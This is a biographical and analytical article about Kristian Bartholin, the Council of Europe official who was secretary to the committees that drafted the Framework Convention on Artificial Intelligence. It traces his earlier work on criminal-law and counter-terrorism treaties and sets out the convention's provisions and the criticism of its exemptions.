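# Kristian Bartholin, Council of Europe lawyer and secretary to the committees behind its AI treaty

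## Legal training and career before artificial intelligence

Kristian Bartholin is a Danish lawyer who was secretary to the two Council of Europe committees that prepared and negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty dealing with AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. He also headed the Digital Development Unit, which houses the secretariat for the organisation's AI work. Before working on AI, he spent ten years as a civil servant in Denmark and at the European Commission, then thirteen years in Strasbourg, where he worked mostly on criminal law and terrorism.

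Little about Bartholin is public. The dates of his career come from one official speaker biography, *Kristian Bartholin*, on the events site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It lists his titles and years but doesn't describe what he did in each post. A few Council of Europe meeting papers name him, and in 2015 he published an article about a treaty in his field.

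### How the Council of Europe makes a treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. In an essay for CIRSD, a think tank, former Secretary General Thorbjørn Jagland called it Europe's oldest international organisation. The member governments sit on its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers. Its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments.

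A treaty usually begins when the Committee of Ministers gives a committee of government experts written terms of reference that set a subject and a deadline. The experts negotiate a draft, and in criminal matters a permanent steering committee then reviews and finalises it. The Committee of Ministers asks the Parliamentary Assembly for a non-binding opinion on the draft, then adopts the text. Adoption alone does not bind any state. Governments must sign and then ratify the treaty, and it enters into force once enough of them have done so.

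A committee secretary belongs to the Secretariat, the permanent staff who serve a committee of governments. They have no vote, but they write much of what the governments vote on. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Trafficking*, a 2011 mandate for a treaty on human organs, member governments appointed the experts. The European Union, the Parliamentary Assembly and observer states (non-members such as the United States, Canada and Japan) could attend without a vote. The committee was to work "on the basis of drafts prepared by the Secretariat".

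The rest of the job is paperwork done on the committee's instructions. At one session in June 2011, the Council of Europe's committee on crime told its staff to gather governments' comments on a draft text about foreign prisoners, amend an opinion on how non-member states may join treaties, and revise the committee's own draft terms of reference, according to the Council's *List of Decisions of the 60th Plenary Session* (2011). The delegates asked to see those terms before they went to the ministers. A secretary can therefore have real influence over wording, but governments see it and can change it.

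### Denmark, Brussels and the anti-torture committee, 1996–2008

Bartholin received a master's degree in law from the University of Copenhagen in 1996. From 1997 to 2000 he worked in the asylum and international affairs departments of the Danish Immigration Service. He then spent three years in the international divisions of the Ministry of the Interior and of the ministry for refugees, immigration and integration. His title in all these jobs was head of section, which in the Danish civil service normally means a graduate official who manages no staff.

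From 2003 to 2007 he worked at the European Commission, the EU's executive, as a seconded national expert, on temporary loan from a national administration. The biography does not name his department or describe his work there.

He joined the Council of Europe in 2007 as an administrator in the secretariat of its Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT). The CPT monitors states under an existing treaty by sending independent experts into prisons, police stations and other places of detention. The experts report to the government concerned on how it treats the people it holds. Bartholin stayed for about a year, and the biography does not link him to any particular visit or report.

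### Criminal law, 2008–2012

In 2008 he moved to the Criminal Law Division, where he began working on treaties as co-secretary of the European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC). According to the Council of Europe's *About the European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC)*, member states use this steering committee to set common standards on criminal law, criminal procedure and the treatment of offenders. Its December 2011 agenda included foreign prisoners, a code of ethics for prison staff, cybercrime, match-fixing and maritime piracy.

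This committee system produced several treaties while he was there, including the MEDICRIME Convention on counterfeit medicines. Eleven specialists finished a preliminary draft of the convention in February 2009, and a committee open to all member states and observers negotiated it that June and September (Council of Europe, 2009). In January 2010 the Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly, together with a third protocol to the European Convention on Extradition (Council of Europe, 2010). A fourth extradition protocol went to the ministers in June 2011. Bartholin is linked to these three texts only through his general post as co-secretary.

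The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2011) for the CDPC's December session names Bartholin as an administrative officer, co-secretary to the CDPC and secretary to the PC-TO, the expert committee mandated to draft the organ-trafficking treaty. Carlo Chiaromonte, the head of the division, was the CDPC's secretary. The PC-TO first met the week after the session.

The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2015) describes how the treaty was drafted. A joint study by the Council of Europe and the United Nations recommended a treaty in 2009. Existing law covered people whom traffickers coerced or deceived into giving up an organ, but did not sufficiently cover donors who had agreed to the removal. In November 2010 the Committee of Ministers asked three steering committees what a treaty might contain, and they reported in April 2011. The ministers set up the PC-TO that July.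 It met four times in Strasbourg between December 2011 and October 2012, and the CDPC approved the text in December 2012.

The experts settled some of their harder questions by leaving them to national law. They gave up on a single definition of organ trafficking and listed the criminal acts instead. States disagreed about whether to prosecute people who sell or receive an organ, so the convention lets each state decide. It always requires states to criminalise the conduct of a surgeon who carries out the illicit operation. Some delegations wanted an exception for donors who cannot legally consent, including children, and obtained a narrow right to opt out for these cases.

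The later stages took longer than the drafting. In July 2013 the ministers' deputies sent the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) for an opinion (Council of Europe, 2013). PACE welcomed the draft in a draft opinion and recalled that it had been "closely involved" in preparing the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 9 July 2014, three years after creating the PC-TO (Plachta, 2014, *Council of Europe Adopts Convention Against Trafficking in Human Organs*). Signing began in Santiago de Compostela in March 2015. States that join the treaty commit to cooperating as widely as possible in investigations, according to europewatchdog.info's *Council of Europe Convention against Trafficking in Human Organs*.

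The mandate required the Secretariat to prepare drafts, and Bartholin was the committee's secretary when it began, so he very probably contributed to the early texts. This is an inference from his post; the explanatory report does not mention him. He changed jobs in 2012, but the biography does not give the month, so he may have left before the last of the four meetings.

### Counter-terrorism, 2012–2020

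From 2012 Bartholin was deputy head of the Counter-Terrorism Division and, according to the biography, co-secretary of its committee, the Committee of Experts on Terrorism (CODEXTER). The Council of Europe set up CODEXTER in 2003 to coordinate its counter-terrorism work. Each state appoints one or more experts and has one vote, according to europewatchdog.info's *Fight against Terrorism and CODEXTER*. In January 2018 it became the Committee on Counter-Terrorism (CDCT). Chiaromonte was again Bartholin's superior. The University of Strasbourg's *Organisation* lists him as head of the division, and meeting reports from 2017 and 2019 list him as secretary to the committee.

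The main treaty of these years was a protocol on "foreign terrorist fighters", people who travel abroad to join or train with a terrorist group. Bartholin described how it came about in *The Additional Protocol to the Council of Europe Convention* (2015), an article for the European criminal-law journal *eucrim*. The UN Security Council had passed a resolution on such fighters in September 2014, when large numbers of Europeans were going to Syria and Iraq. On 22 January 2015 the Committee of Ministers created a committee, the COD-CTE, to draft a supplement to the organisation's 2005 convention on preventing terrorism. The COD-CTE wrote its draft between 23 February and 26 March, CODEXTER finalised it in April, and the ministers adopted it on 19 May, less than four months after creating the committee.

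The Justice Initiative (2016), a human rights law group, recalled that in February 2015 it had written with Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists to object to the hurried timetable and to drafting that was at first closed to the public and civil society. It credited the committee with a positive step afterwards. The Parliamentary Assembly also had little time. The ministers asked for its opinion on 20 April, and it considered the matter under its urgent procedure and voiced reservations, according to Agence Europe's *PACE reservations on draft additional protocol to terrorism prevention convention* (2015).

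Bartholin's article is mostly a provision-by-provision guide, and its best passages explain why the protocol differs from what the ministers or the Security Council had asked for. The mandate called for an offence of "being recruited" for terrorism. The drafters could not agree on whether accepting a recruiter's offer or being an inactive member was enough, so they replaced it with an offence of taking part in a group's activities for the purpose of terrorism. In the central provision, on travel abroad, they allowed each state to attach conditions that its constitution requires. The UN resolution contained no such leeway, and Bartholin presents it as the way to bring in countries that would otherwise face fundamental legal obstacles. The protocol requires states to punish people who organise a fighter's journey only if they know its purpose, which excludes, in his example, a travel agent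 who sells a ticket with only a vague suspicion about the customer.

At the end of the article, he gives his own views, which he notes are not necessarily those of the Council of Europe. He argues that the main remaining legal problem is that states have no common definition of terrorism. He thinks this does little harm to individuals, who can look up what their own country's law forbids, but does damage when one state asks another to extradite a suspect and the two define the crime differently. Throughout the article he calls the negotiators "the drafters" and never mentions any role of his own. His division staffed CODEXTER, so he was close to the work, but it is not known whether he also served the COD-CTE.

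Seventeen countries and the European Union signed the protocol in Riga on 22 October 2015 (Agence Europe, *Additional protocol to anti-terrorism convention signed by 17 countries and EU*, 2015). It entered into force in July 2017. By May 2019, only sixteen states had ratified it, compared with forty for the parent convention.

The committee dealt with the question of how to define terrorism throughout Bartholin's time there. In May 2013, some delegations thought a comprehensive worldwide convention on terrorism would be difficult or even impossible because states disagreed about its legal definition, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2013). By November 2017 the Secretariat had written a discussion paper on a definition for Europe. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2017) attributes the paper only to the Secretariat, though Bartholin's article suggests he may have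 been involved. A sub-group of the CDCT concluded in 2019 that governments could feasibly agree on a definition. They had still not done so when the committee drew up its priorities for 2023–2027, which include negotiating one, according to the Council of Europe's page about the CDCT.

Most of the committee's other output was soft law, meaning non-binding recommendations and guidelines for states. In November 2017 CODEXTER approved a recommendation on terrorists who act alone, after a year of work by a drafting group and a paragraph-by-paragraph reading of the text. The committee also had a 24-hour network of national contact points to exchange police information about foreign fighters. The Secretariat did much of the preparation. In 2019 it produced draft guidelines on links between terrorism and organised crime, and a preliminary handbook on the warning signs that a radicalised person may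 attack.

Bartholin appears by name in these papers mainly as a representative. In July 2017 he and the committee's chairman, Alexandros Stavropoulos of Greece, attended a session of the EU Council's working party on terrorism in Brussels. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report and List of Items discussed and Decisions taken* (2019) places him at two meetings outside the European institutions in April of that year. At the first, an Association of Southeast Asian Nations meeting on violent extremism, he presented the Council of Europe's counter-terrorism strategy and stressed the need for cooperation between regions. Three weeks later he represented the organisation at UN headquarters in New York, where Security Council committees had invited it to brief them on terrorism and organised crime in Europe.

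By then he had served intergovernmental committees for more than a decade. He probably learned treaty negotiation there, especially in the criminal law post, where he had his own drafting committee. His counter-terrorism post ended in 2020, and the biography lists nothing more until 2022, when his work with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence began.

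## Secretary to the two committees on artificial intelligence

The Council of Europe prepared its AI treaty in two committees. From 2019 to 2021, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether a legal framework on AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), set up in 2022, negotiated the text. Bartholin was secretary to both, but he joined CAHAI late, when its main study was already in draft.

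### How he came to the post, 2020–2021

Bartholin worked for the Digital Development Unit and the CAI "as from 2022", according to his OECD biography. The biography does not mention CAHAI, but that committee's lists of participants partly fill the gap after 2020.

CAHAI's bureau, the small group of national delegates who steer the committee between full meetings, met online on 23 November 2020. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) lists Clementina Barbaro and Ursula Sticker, who had just joined, as co-secretaries. Bartholin is not on the list. By 5 July 2021 he was co-secretary with Barbaro, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). At CAHAI's last full meeting, which opened on 30 November 2021, the Council of Europe listed him as secretary and Louise Riondel as co-secretary, and no longer listed Barbaro.

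He therefore probably joined between the last weeks of 2020 and the middle of 2021, and became the senior of the two secretaries in the second half of 2021.

| Meeting | Who led the secretariat | Staff listed, with assistants and trainees |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI bureau, November 2020 | Barbaro and Sticker | 6 |
| CAHAI, July 2021 | Barbaro and Bartholin | 8 |
| CAHAI, November–December 2021 | Bartholin, with Riondel | 8 |
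| CAI, March 2024 | Bartholin, with Riondel | 5 |
| CAI, November 2025 | Albina Ovcearenco | 5 |
| CDNET, the new steering committee on digital technologies, April 2026 | Albina Ovcearenco | 9 |

The organisation's reasons for choosing him are not recorded, but he probably did not move far within it. Jan Kleijssen, a senior official who spoke at CAHAI's meetings, was director for both the information society and action against crime. Claire Robins, an assistant from the Counter-Terrorism Division, was already working for CAHAI in November 2020. At that month's bureau meeting, Kleijssen promised the delegates the Secretariat's full support and "all its experience in legal drafting". The committee was about to move from studying AI to outlining a legal text, and Bartholin had spent years supporting treaty drafters.

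### What the secretariat did

CAHAI held only six full meetings in just over two years. Three working groups did most of the work between meetings: one on policy, one on consultation and outreach and, from 2021, one on the legal framework. The groups were chaired by national delegates, most of whom had other jobs. CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin, was an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court. The secretariat circulated the papers among all these people.

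The secretariat's work on a meeting began with the agenda and accompanying documents. For the July 2021 meeting, delegates received progress reports from two working groups, the minutes of seven working-group meetings, an analysis of a public consultation, and the consultation responses in three volumes. The agenda carried a warning, headed "ATTENTION!", that each volume was more than 500 pages long.

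The secretariat organised governments' comments on drafts. In November 2020 Strojin instructed it to compile all the delegations' comments on the draft feasibility study by chapter and paragraph. He also wanted the next version ready in good time for the full meeting three weeks later. Such a compilation lets a committee see every objection to a disputed paragraph at once. It is the clearest example of the secretariat's work in CAHAI's papers, but it predates Bartholin's first appearance on any of the committee's lists.

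At the same meeting the staff also presented a paper on working methods for 2021, which gave each working group its tasks, and the bureau welcomed it. They told the bureau which outside organisations had applied for observer status, what majority an applicant needed and whether the video platform could handle a vote. In July 2021 the committee heard five more applicants, admitted them all and told the Secretariat to inform them.

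More people shared in the drafting. Several people wrote the chapters of the feasibility study, and Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry, who chaired the policy group, thanked them for finishing a complex job in a very short time. For the treaty, the CAI's chair prepared the working drafts with the Secretariat's help and put them forward.

The meeting report came last, and it may have been where the staff's choice of words mattered most. At the July 2021 meeting, for example, delegates debated on Monday and Tuesday and were due to adopt the report on Wednesday morning, so the secretariat had very little time to turn two days of argument into a text that everyone could accept. Delegations disagreed on several of the six questions the legal group had put to the committee.

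There was no clear majority on whether a treaty should regulate research on AI systems. The report concluded that it might be "prudent not to proceed" with the matter in a binding treaty covering all sectors, though a later non-binding text could address it. According to the report, the delegates' remarks on the use of AI in public administration suggested that the treaty should stay general and leave details to later instruments. Some delegations considered civil liability a matter for national law while others wanted common rules, and the report referred the question back to the legal group.

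Conclusions like the first two also served as instructions to the next drafters about what to leave out. The delegations read and adopted the report, so the decisions were theirs, but someone on the staff had to draft the wording first. Bartholin was one of the two co-secretaries at that meeting. It is unknown whether he wrote any of these passages, because CAHAI's reports name the directors, Kleijssen and Claudia Luciani, when they speak, but attribute everything the secretaries contributed to "the Secretariat".

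### From feasibility study to possible elements

The Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI its terms of reference on 11 September 2019. CAHAI's first large task was the feasibility study. By November 2020 Teves's group had compared the possible kinds of legal instrument, and he told the bureau that the group considered a binding instrument the most appropriate. Luciani described the draft as proposing a mix of binding and non-binding instruments. Kleijssen added that the Parliamentary Assembly had just called for a binding one. The bureau wanted the policy group to suggest a direction, but was wary of settling the matter before the full committee had debated it.

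The study that CAHAI adopted in December 2020 found that no international treaty dealt specifically with the risks of AI. It recommended combining a general binding treaty with non-binding texts for particular sectors. The study shaped the committees' later work, but Bartholin probably had little or nothing to do with it.

For the consultation that followed, the bureau had asked for an online survey with short, precise questions, open to anyone in a relevant sector. Andrey Neznamov, who chaired the outreach group and worked on AI regulation at the Russian bank Sberbank, presented the results in July 2021. The committee told the policy and legal groups to take the results into account. One delegation, not named in the report, asked for the responses to be treated with nuance.

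The five outside organisations that CAHAI admitted as observers in July were the Istanbul Bar Association, the Law Society of Ireland, the campaign group Global Partners Digital, the German engineering association VDE and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies. Existing observers included Human Rights Watch, AlgorithmWatch and several large technology firms, although many of the firms sent nobody. Luciani had praised the process as inclusive in November 2020.

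At its last meeting, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, CAHAI agreed on the paper *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, which proposed a binding "transversal" treaty, one setting general principles for all sectors. This was largely in line with the July guidance. The paper is the first of the main AI documents that Bartholin clearly helped to bring through a committee. He was co-secretary for at least the last five months of its preparation and secretary when the delegates approved it.

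American interest was growing too. The United States had nobody on the list for July 2021, but in December it sent three officials, two of them from the White House science office.

### Negotiating the treaty, 2022–2024

The Committee of Ministers approved the creation of the CAI in 2021, according to *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, a timeline by Digital Watch, a service that follows digital policy. Its mandate settled the question that CAHAI had studied. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, wrote in a 2023 Council of Europe brochure that the ministers had told the CAI to prepare "a legally binding instrument" that was also "conducive to innovation".

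The CAI first met in Rome on 4–6 April 2022, in person and online, according to the Azerbaijani news agency SIA's *The director of E-Government Development Center attended the meeting*. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who had sat on CAHAI's bureau, became the CAI's chair, and Bartholin was its secretary. Russia, which had sent seven people to CAHAI's final meeting, had no seat on the new committee because the Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

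Negotiations started slowly. The European Union was preparing its own AI Act, which covered many of the same issues, and the European Commission needed the member states' permission to negotiate a treaty on their behalf. It asked for that mandate in August 2022, and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, granted it in November. More than half of the Council of Europe's members belong to the EU, so the CAI could hardly begin negotiating a text without them, and the chair's first draft was delayed.

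In January 2023 the CAI created a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty, meaning states and the EU. Civil society organisations and companies kept their places in the full committee but could not attend the sessions where governments negotiated the wording. The news site Euractiv reported that month that the United States had asked for this arrangement because it did not want to show its negotiating positions to anyone not representing a government.

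Civil society organisations with observer status objected that the decision broke with CAHAI's open practice and the Council of Europe's own standards on public participation. The case for the closed group was that diplomats compromise more easily in private, and that observers would still see drafts and could comment on them when the full committee met.

Both arguments have some merit. The Council of Europe (2024) listed more than twenty civil society and professional organisations as attending the full meeting in March 2024, including AlgorithmWatch, the International Commission of Jurists and the European Trade Union Confederation, so they were not shut out of the process. But it is much harder for outsiders to change a text that governments have already negotiated in private, and the public cannot easily tell which state asked for a particular compromise. Human rights groups made a similar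 complaint in 2015 about the protocol on foreign terrorist fighters.

The CAI's governments made the decision on the drafting group. No available account records that Bartholin proposed it, defended it in the meeting or advised against it. His office had to carry out the decision, serving the closed negotiations while dealing with the organisations the governments had excluded from them.

Substantive talks began in spring 2023. The full committee met on 19–21 April, and in July the Council of Europe published a consolidated working draft. Schneider had prepared it with the Secretariat's assistance, and that phrase is about the most credit the staff receive for the text in the negotiating papers. It doesn't separate Bartholin's contribution from those of Riondel and their colleagues, or legal choices from help with editing.

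By the time the CAI finished the text, in the week of 11 March 2024, the delegations had become much larger than the secretariat. Japan registered sixteen people, and the United States registered seven from the State Department, the Justice Department and the White House. The secretariat consisted of Bartholin, Riondel, the administrator Vadim Pak and two assistants. It also had legal support from elsewhere in the Council of Europe, as the list of participants includes Jörg Polakiewicz, the director of legal advice, and Ana Gomez, the head of the Treaty Office. This is another reason not to attribute a particular clause to Bartholin.

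The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, a little over two years after the CAI first met. Most of a year had passed before substantive talks began. The organ-trafficking convention had taken longer, at three years.

### The handover

The CAI went on meeting after the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Bartholin stopped being its secretary within the following year or so. An OECD events listing gives him both his titles for a session on 15 May 2025, but this is weak evidence that he still held them. Speaker profiles often stay online unchanged, and the same profile covers a session from June 2024. The CAI was also meeting in Strasbourg on 14 and 15 May 2025, and its secretary would normally attend.

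The management above Bartholin changed in the same period. Patrick Penninckx headed the Information Society Department in March 2024. At the committee's May 2025 meeting, Matthias Kloth introduced himself as head of a department for digital governance and sport, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de Reunion* (2025).

Albina Ovcearenco was the CAI's secretary when it met on 3–5 November 2025. The Council of Europe lists four colleagues with her, but not Bartholin or Riondel. In March 2024, when she was head of the Data Protection Division, Ovcearenco had represented the committee for the organisation's data protection convention at the meeting that finalised the treaty's text. Pak had stayed on and was now senior legal adviser.

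The secretary therefore changed before the committee did. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) held its first full meeting on 16–17 April 2026, after a conference on the technologies it is to cover. The delegates elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). Both men had been national delegates to CAHAI. States from well beyond Europe also took part, including Australia, Brazil, Ghana and Kazakhstan. The United States sent only an economic assistant from its observer's office.

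Ovcearenco is CDNET's secretary. Bartholin is not among the nine people the Council of Europe lists in the Digital Development Unit, which he used to head, or among the delegates, experts, invited speakers and other officials listed at the meeting. According to the lists, he left as secretary between March 2024 and November 2025. The exact date, the reason and his present post are not publicly established.

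## How Bartholin has explained the treaty, and what its critics say

Very little of what Bartholin has said publicly about the Framework Convention is on record. Conference programmes list him on two panels, but there is no known recording, transcript or report of his remarks at either, and no known interview or article in which he explains the treaty. The official explanation comes mainly from Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe's director for security, integrity and the rule of law. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, and the national delegates have spoken more candidly.

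### His public appearances

Both panels were at the Privacy Symposium, a yearly data protection conference in Venice. According to his speaker profile, Bartholin was on a 45-minute panel on 13 June 2024, four weeks after the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty. In the programme entry, *International Regulatory Framework for AI* (2024), the organisers asked the speakers to present the latest work on AI rules at the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD, and to say when the world could realistically expect progress towards a common framework.

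The second panel, on 15 May 2025, was about generative AI in policing and national security. An advance notice, *Privacy Symposium Conference*, lists Bartholin alongside speakers from Europol, Interpol and OpenAI, with the law professor Theodore Christakis as chair. They were to discuss how security agencies could use these tools without compromising human rights, and how AI companies handle governments' requests for access to their systems and data. The subject suited Bartholin's counter-terrorism background, but he may not have attended because the panel clashed with the CAI's meeting in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe's *Participation at the Venice Privacy Symposium 2025* (2025) mentions the panel without naming him.

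Bartholin seems to have attended a discussion of the treaty on 19 June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. According to the machine-made transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, saw "Christian" in the room and thanked him. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's, thanked "Christian, Badim and Luis" of the secretariat, almost certainly Bartholin, Vadim Pak and Louise Riondel. The transcript has no remarks by Bartholin.

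Schneider described the secretariat's position at that session. He recalled "hard fights" over whether to write a European treaty, built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, or one that countries elsewhere would also want to join. Critics in the media had accused him of being too inviting to non-Europeans. Schneider said he was convinced the treaty needed global reach, "and so was the Secretariat", because most AI systems come from countries outside the European Union or outside Europe. Bartholin ran the secretariat, so he probably agreed, but this is his chairman's account of its position, not a statement by Bartholin himself.

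Delegates have continued to do much of the explaining. Jasper Finke, the head of Germany's delegation, presented the treaty at another EuroDIG session in 2025, and Hernández Ramos presented it at the Venice symposium a year later.

### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention is short, at twelve pages and 36 articles. It covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The lifecycle runs from design and development through use to decommissioning, so a government has to consider how developers build and test a system as well as what happens once someone uses it.

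The treaty exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. This largely follows CAHAI's guidance of July 2021.

The treaty centers on seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most take only a sentence or two. The article on transparency, for example, requires "adequate" measures suited to the context, including some for identifying AI-generated content, but does not prescribe a label or a technical standard. A state must "adopt or maintain" these measures, so a country whose laws are already good enough need not pass new ones.

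The articles on remedies and risk are more specific. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have an effective remedy, to the extent that the state's existing international obligations require one. Governments must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is. The treaty does not ban any use of AI, but each state must assess whether certain uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

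In her November 2024 speech to an AI policy summit, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Juncher stressed that the treaty creates no new human rights. She said it is meant to ensure that existing rights still hold when an AI system makes or informs a decision. She also said that its principles apply to AI in both the public and private sectors. This is only loosely true, because the treaty gives governments a choice about companies.

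### One recruitment tool, two employers

The choice is in Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope. Suppose a ministry in a country bound by the treaty uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The ministry is a public authority, so the state must apply the Framework Convention to its use of the system. The same is true if the ministry hires a contractor to run the system, because the article also covers private actors working on a public authority's behalf.

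The state must take measures to ensure that the ranking respects equality, that applicants' personal data is protected and that someone is accountable if things go wrong. Its risk rules must take account of what the tool is for and require monitoring and a record of the risks found. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before the tool is first used and after any significant change.

A rejected applicant has some protection too. If the tool could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and, where appropriate, available to her. This information must be enough for her to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. If a chatbot conducts the first interview, the state must seek to ensure, as appropriate, that she knows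 she is not talking to a person. The government can choose to meet these duties through a new statute, instructions to ministries or existing laws.

If a supermarket chain buys the same tool, the state must still "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the same principles and obligations to companies, which would give the supermarket's applicants broadly the same protection as the ministry's. Or it can take "other appropriate measures", which the treaty does not define. These might include existing employment law or official guidance. The state cannot do nothing, and it cannot use the choice to weaken its existing human rights obligations.

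When it signs or ratifies, each government must declare which route it will take, and it may amend the declaration later. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government treaty record, contains three declarations. Norway and the European Union will apply the principles and obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act and other EU law. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The record shows no declaration from the United States, Canada or Japan, so it is still unknown how they would treat the supermarket.

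### The dispute over private companies

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had long wanted a treaty addressed to everyone involved with AI, including companies, according to a report that its Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir wrote on the draft. In April 2024, PACE unanimously approved an opinion based on that report, in which it regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. It argued that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, so treating them differently "creates a significant loophole".

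Others had raised the objection during the negotiations. In an open letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, a coalition of civil society groups asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally. The Council of Europe's own human rights commissioner wanted states to have a positive duty to protect people from violations by either sector.

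The defence is that a stricter text would have lost important countries. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes Canada, Japan and the United States going back and forth with the European Commission, which insisted that the treaty should not exclude companies. At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos said Spain had wanted more, including a specific bill of rights for AI. But some governments did not want to accept detailed international rules before they had national ones, and he said very general principles were the only way to keep them on board.

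Fairchild described Canada's job as keeping the treaty usable for as many states as possible. He agreed the treaty could be better and suggested later protocols might improve it, but said "a half loaf is better than no loaf".

Wolfgang Benedek, of the University of Graz, asked the panel what a binding treaty adds if states can leave implementation to company self-regulation. Hernández Ramos replied that the difficulty arises only outside the EU, where the AI Act does not cover companies. He thought that even there, a general agreement to regulate them was better than nothing. Schneider was less comfortable with the claim that the EU had "no problems", because its governments were struggling to implement the AI Act alongside several other digital laws.

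These answers explain the compromise better than they address Benedek's criticism. A country that chooses "other appropriate measures" must still do something about companies, declare its choice publicly and report on it within two years of joining. That is more than a voluntary code requires. But the wording is so open that it would be hard to show that a government had done too little.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) argues that the treaty has to be understood as a product of negotiation within the Council of Europe, which affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) finds that the flexible, principles-based approach makes the treaty more robust, but that "exemptions of most private sector activities"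 will probably limit its effectiveness. Strictly speaking, the treaty exempts no company, since every state must address the risks companies create, but in a state that does the minimum, the result could be close to what Hoxtell describes.

The defenders were right that flexibility would keep the non-European governments involved. The United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But none of the three has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet oblige any of them to regulate companies.

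### National security and defence

If an intelligence service used the same recruitment tool to screen its applicants, the state could exempt that use from the treaty. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption comes with an understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. Article 3 also excludes national defence altogether, without that condition.

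The civil society coalition had asked negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security, which ARTICLE 19 warned would leave room for human rights abuses. The human rights commissioner wanted any exemption to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate, but the final text sets no such conditions.

In reply, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that the treaty excludes national security activities, but pointed to the article's condition that they must still comply with international law. The treaty also preserves the rights people have under other agreements, so an intelligence service in a Council of Europe state remains subject to the European Convention on Human Rights even when the AI treaty exempts its activities.

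This is a fair answer to the charge that the exemption lets security services violate rights. It is weaker on enforcement, because the state would not have to apply the treaty's rules on risk assessment, documentation and complaints to the service. A rejected applicant would still have a right not to be discriminated against, but she might never learn that an AI system had ranked her. Outside Europe, she also could not turn to the court in Strasbourg. Hoxtell lists the national security exemption, along with the treatment of companies, as a likely limit on the treaty's effectiveness, and the criticism of the exemption follows directly from the treaty's text.

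### General principles and enforcement

Some critics think the obligations are too vague even where they clearly apply. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert quoted by SecurityWeek, called them "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively. The treaty repeatedly uses phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate", for example, and its article on safe innovation merely calls on states to set up controlled environments for testing AI.

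Fairchild defended the treaty as a framework that sets the result and leaves the method open. He compared it to a rule that every country must have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or the length of its tail. Hernández Ramos added that judges can apply general principles case by case, which he thought easier than writing a law in advance for every kind of deepfake or misinformation.

The treaty requires each state that joins to have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Member governments will also meet in a Conference of the Parties, which receives their reports and can make recommendations. The treaty creates no court, and states must settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means. Enforcement will therefore depend mainly on national authorities and courts, which vary a good deal between countries.

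The negotiators themselves found democracy harder to write about than human rights. Fairchild said that delegations understood human rights well but lost that common understanding when they asked what a binding duty to uphold democracy would mean, so they went back to basic principles. Schneider gave disinformation as an example, asking whether people really want governments to tell the media what is true. The treaty instead contains broader duties, such as seeking to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

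They also disagreed about how much the treaty owed to the EU. Hernández Ramos said it could not have existed without the AI Act. Fairchild said it could, and that he had often said so during the talks, to the European Commission's displeasure. He said that "a European body of law is not interesting to Canada" when it is signing an international treaty. The final text lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves, provided they respect the treaty's purpose and apply the treaty fully in their dealings with other parties.

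On innovation, Juncher argued that well-targeted regulation can help growth because it lets people use a technology without fearing that a state or company will abuse it. Hernández Ramos called the conflict between innovation and human rights a false one. Schneider, speaking as an economist, disagreed with him, saying that companies competing to be first have an incentive to go up to the legal limit.

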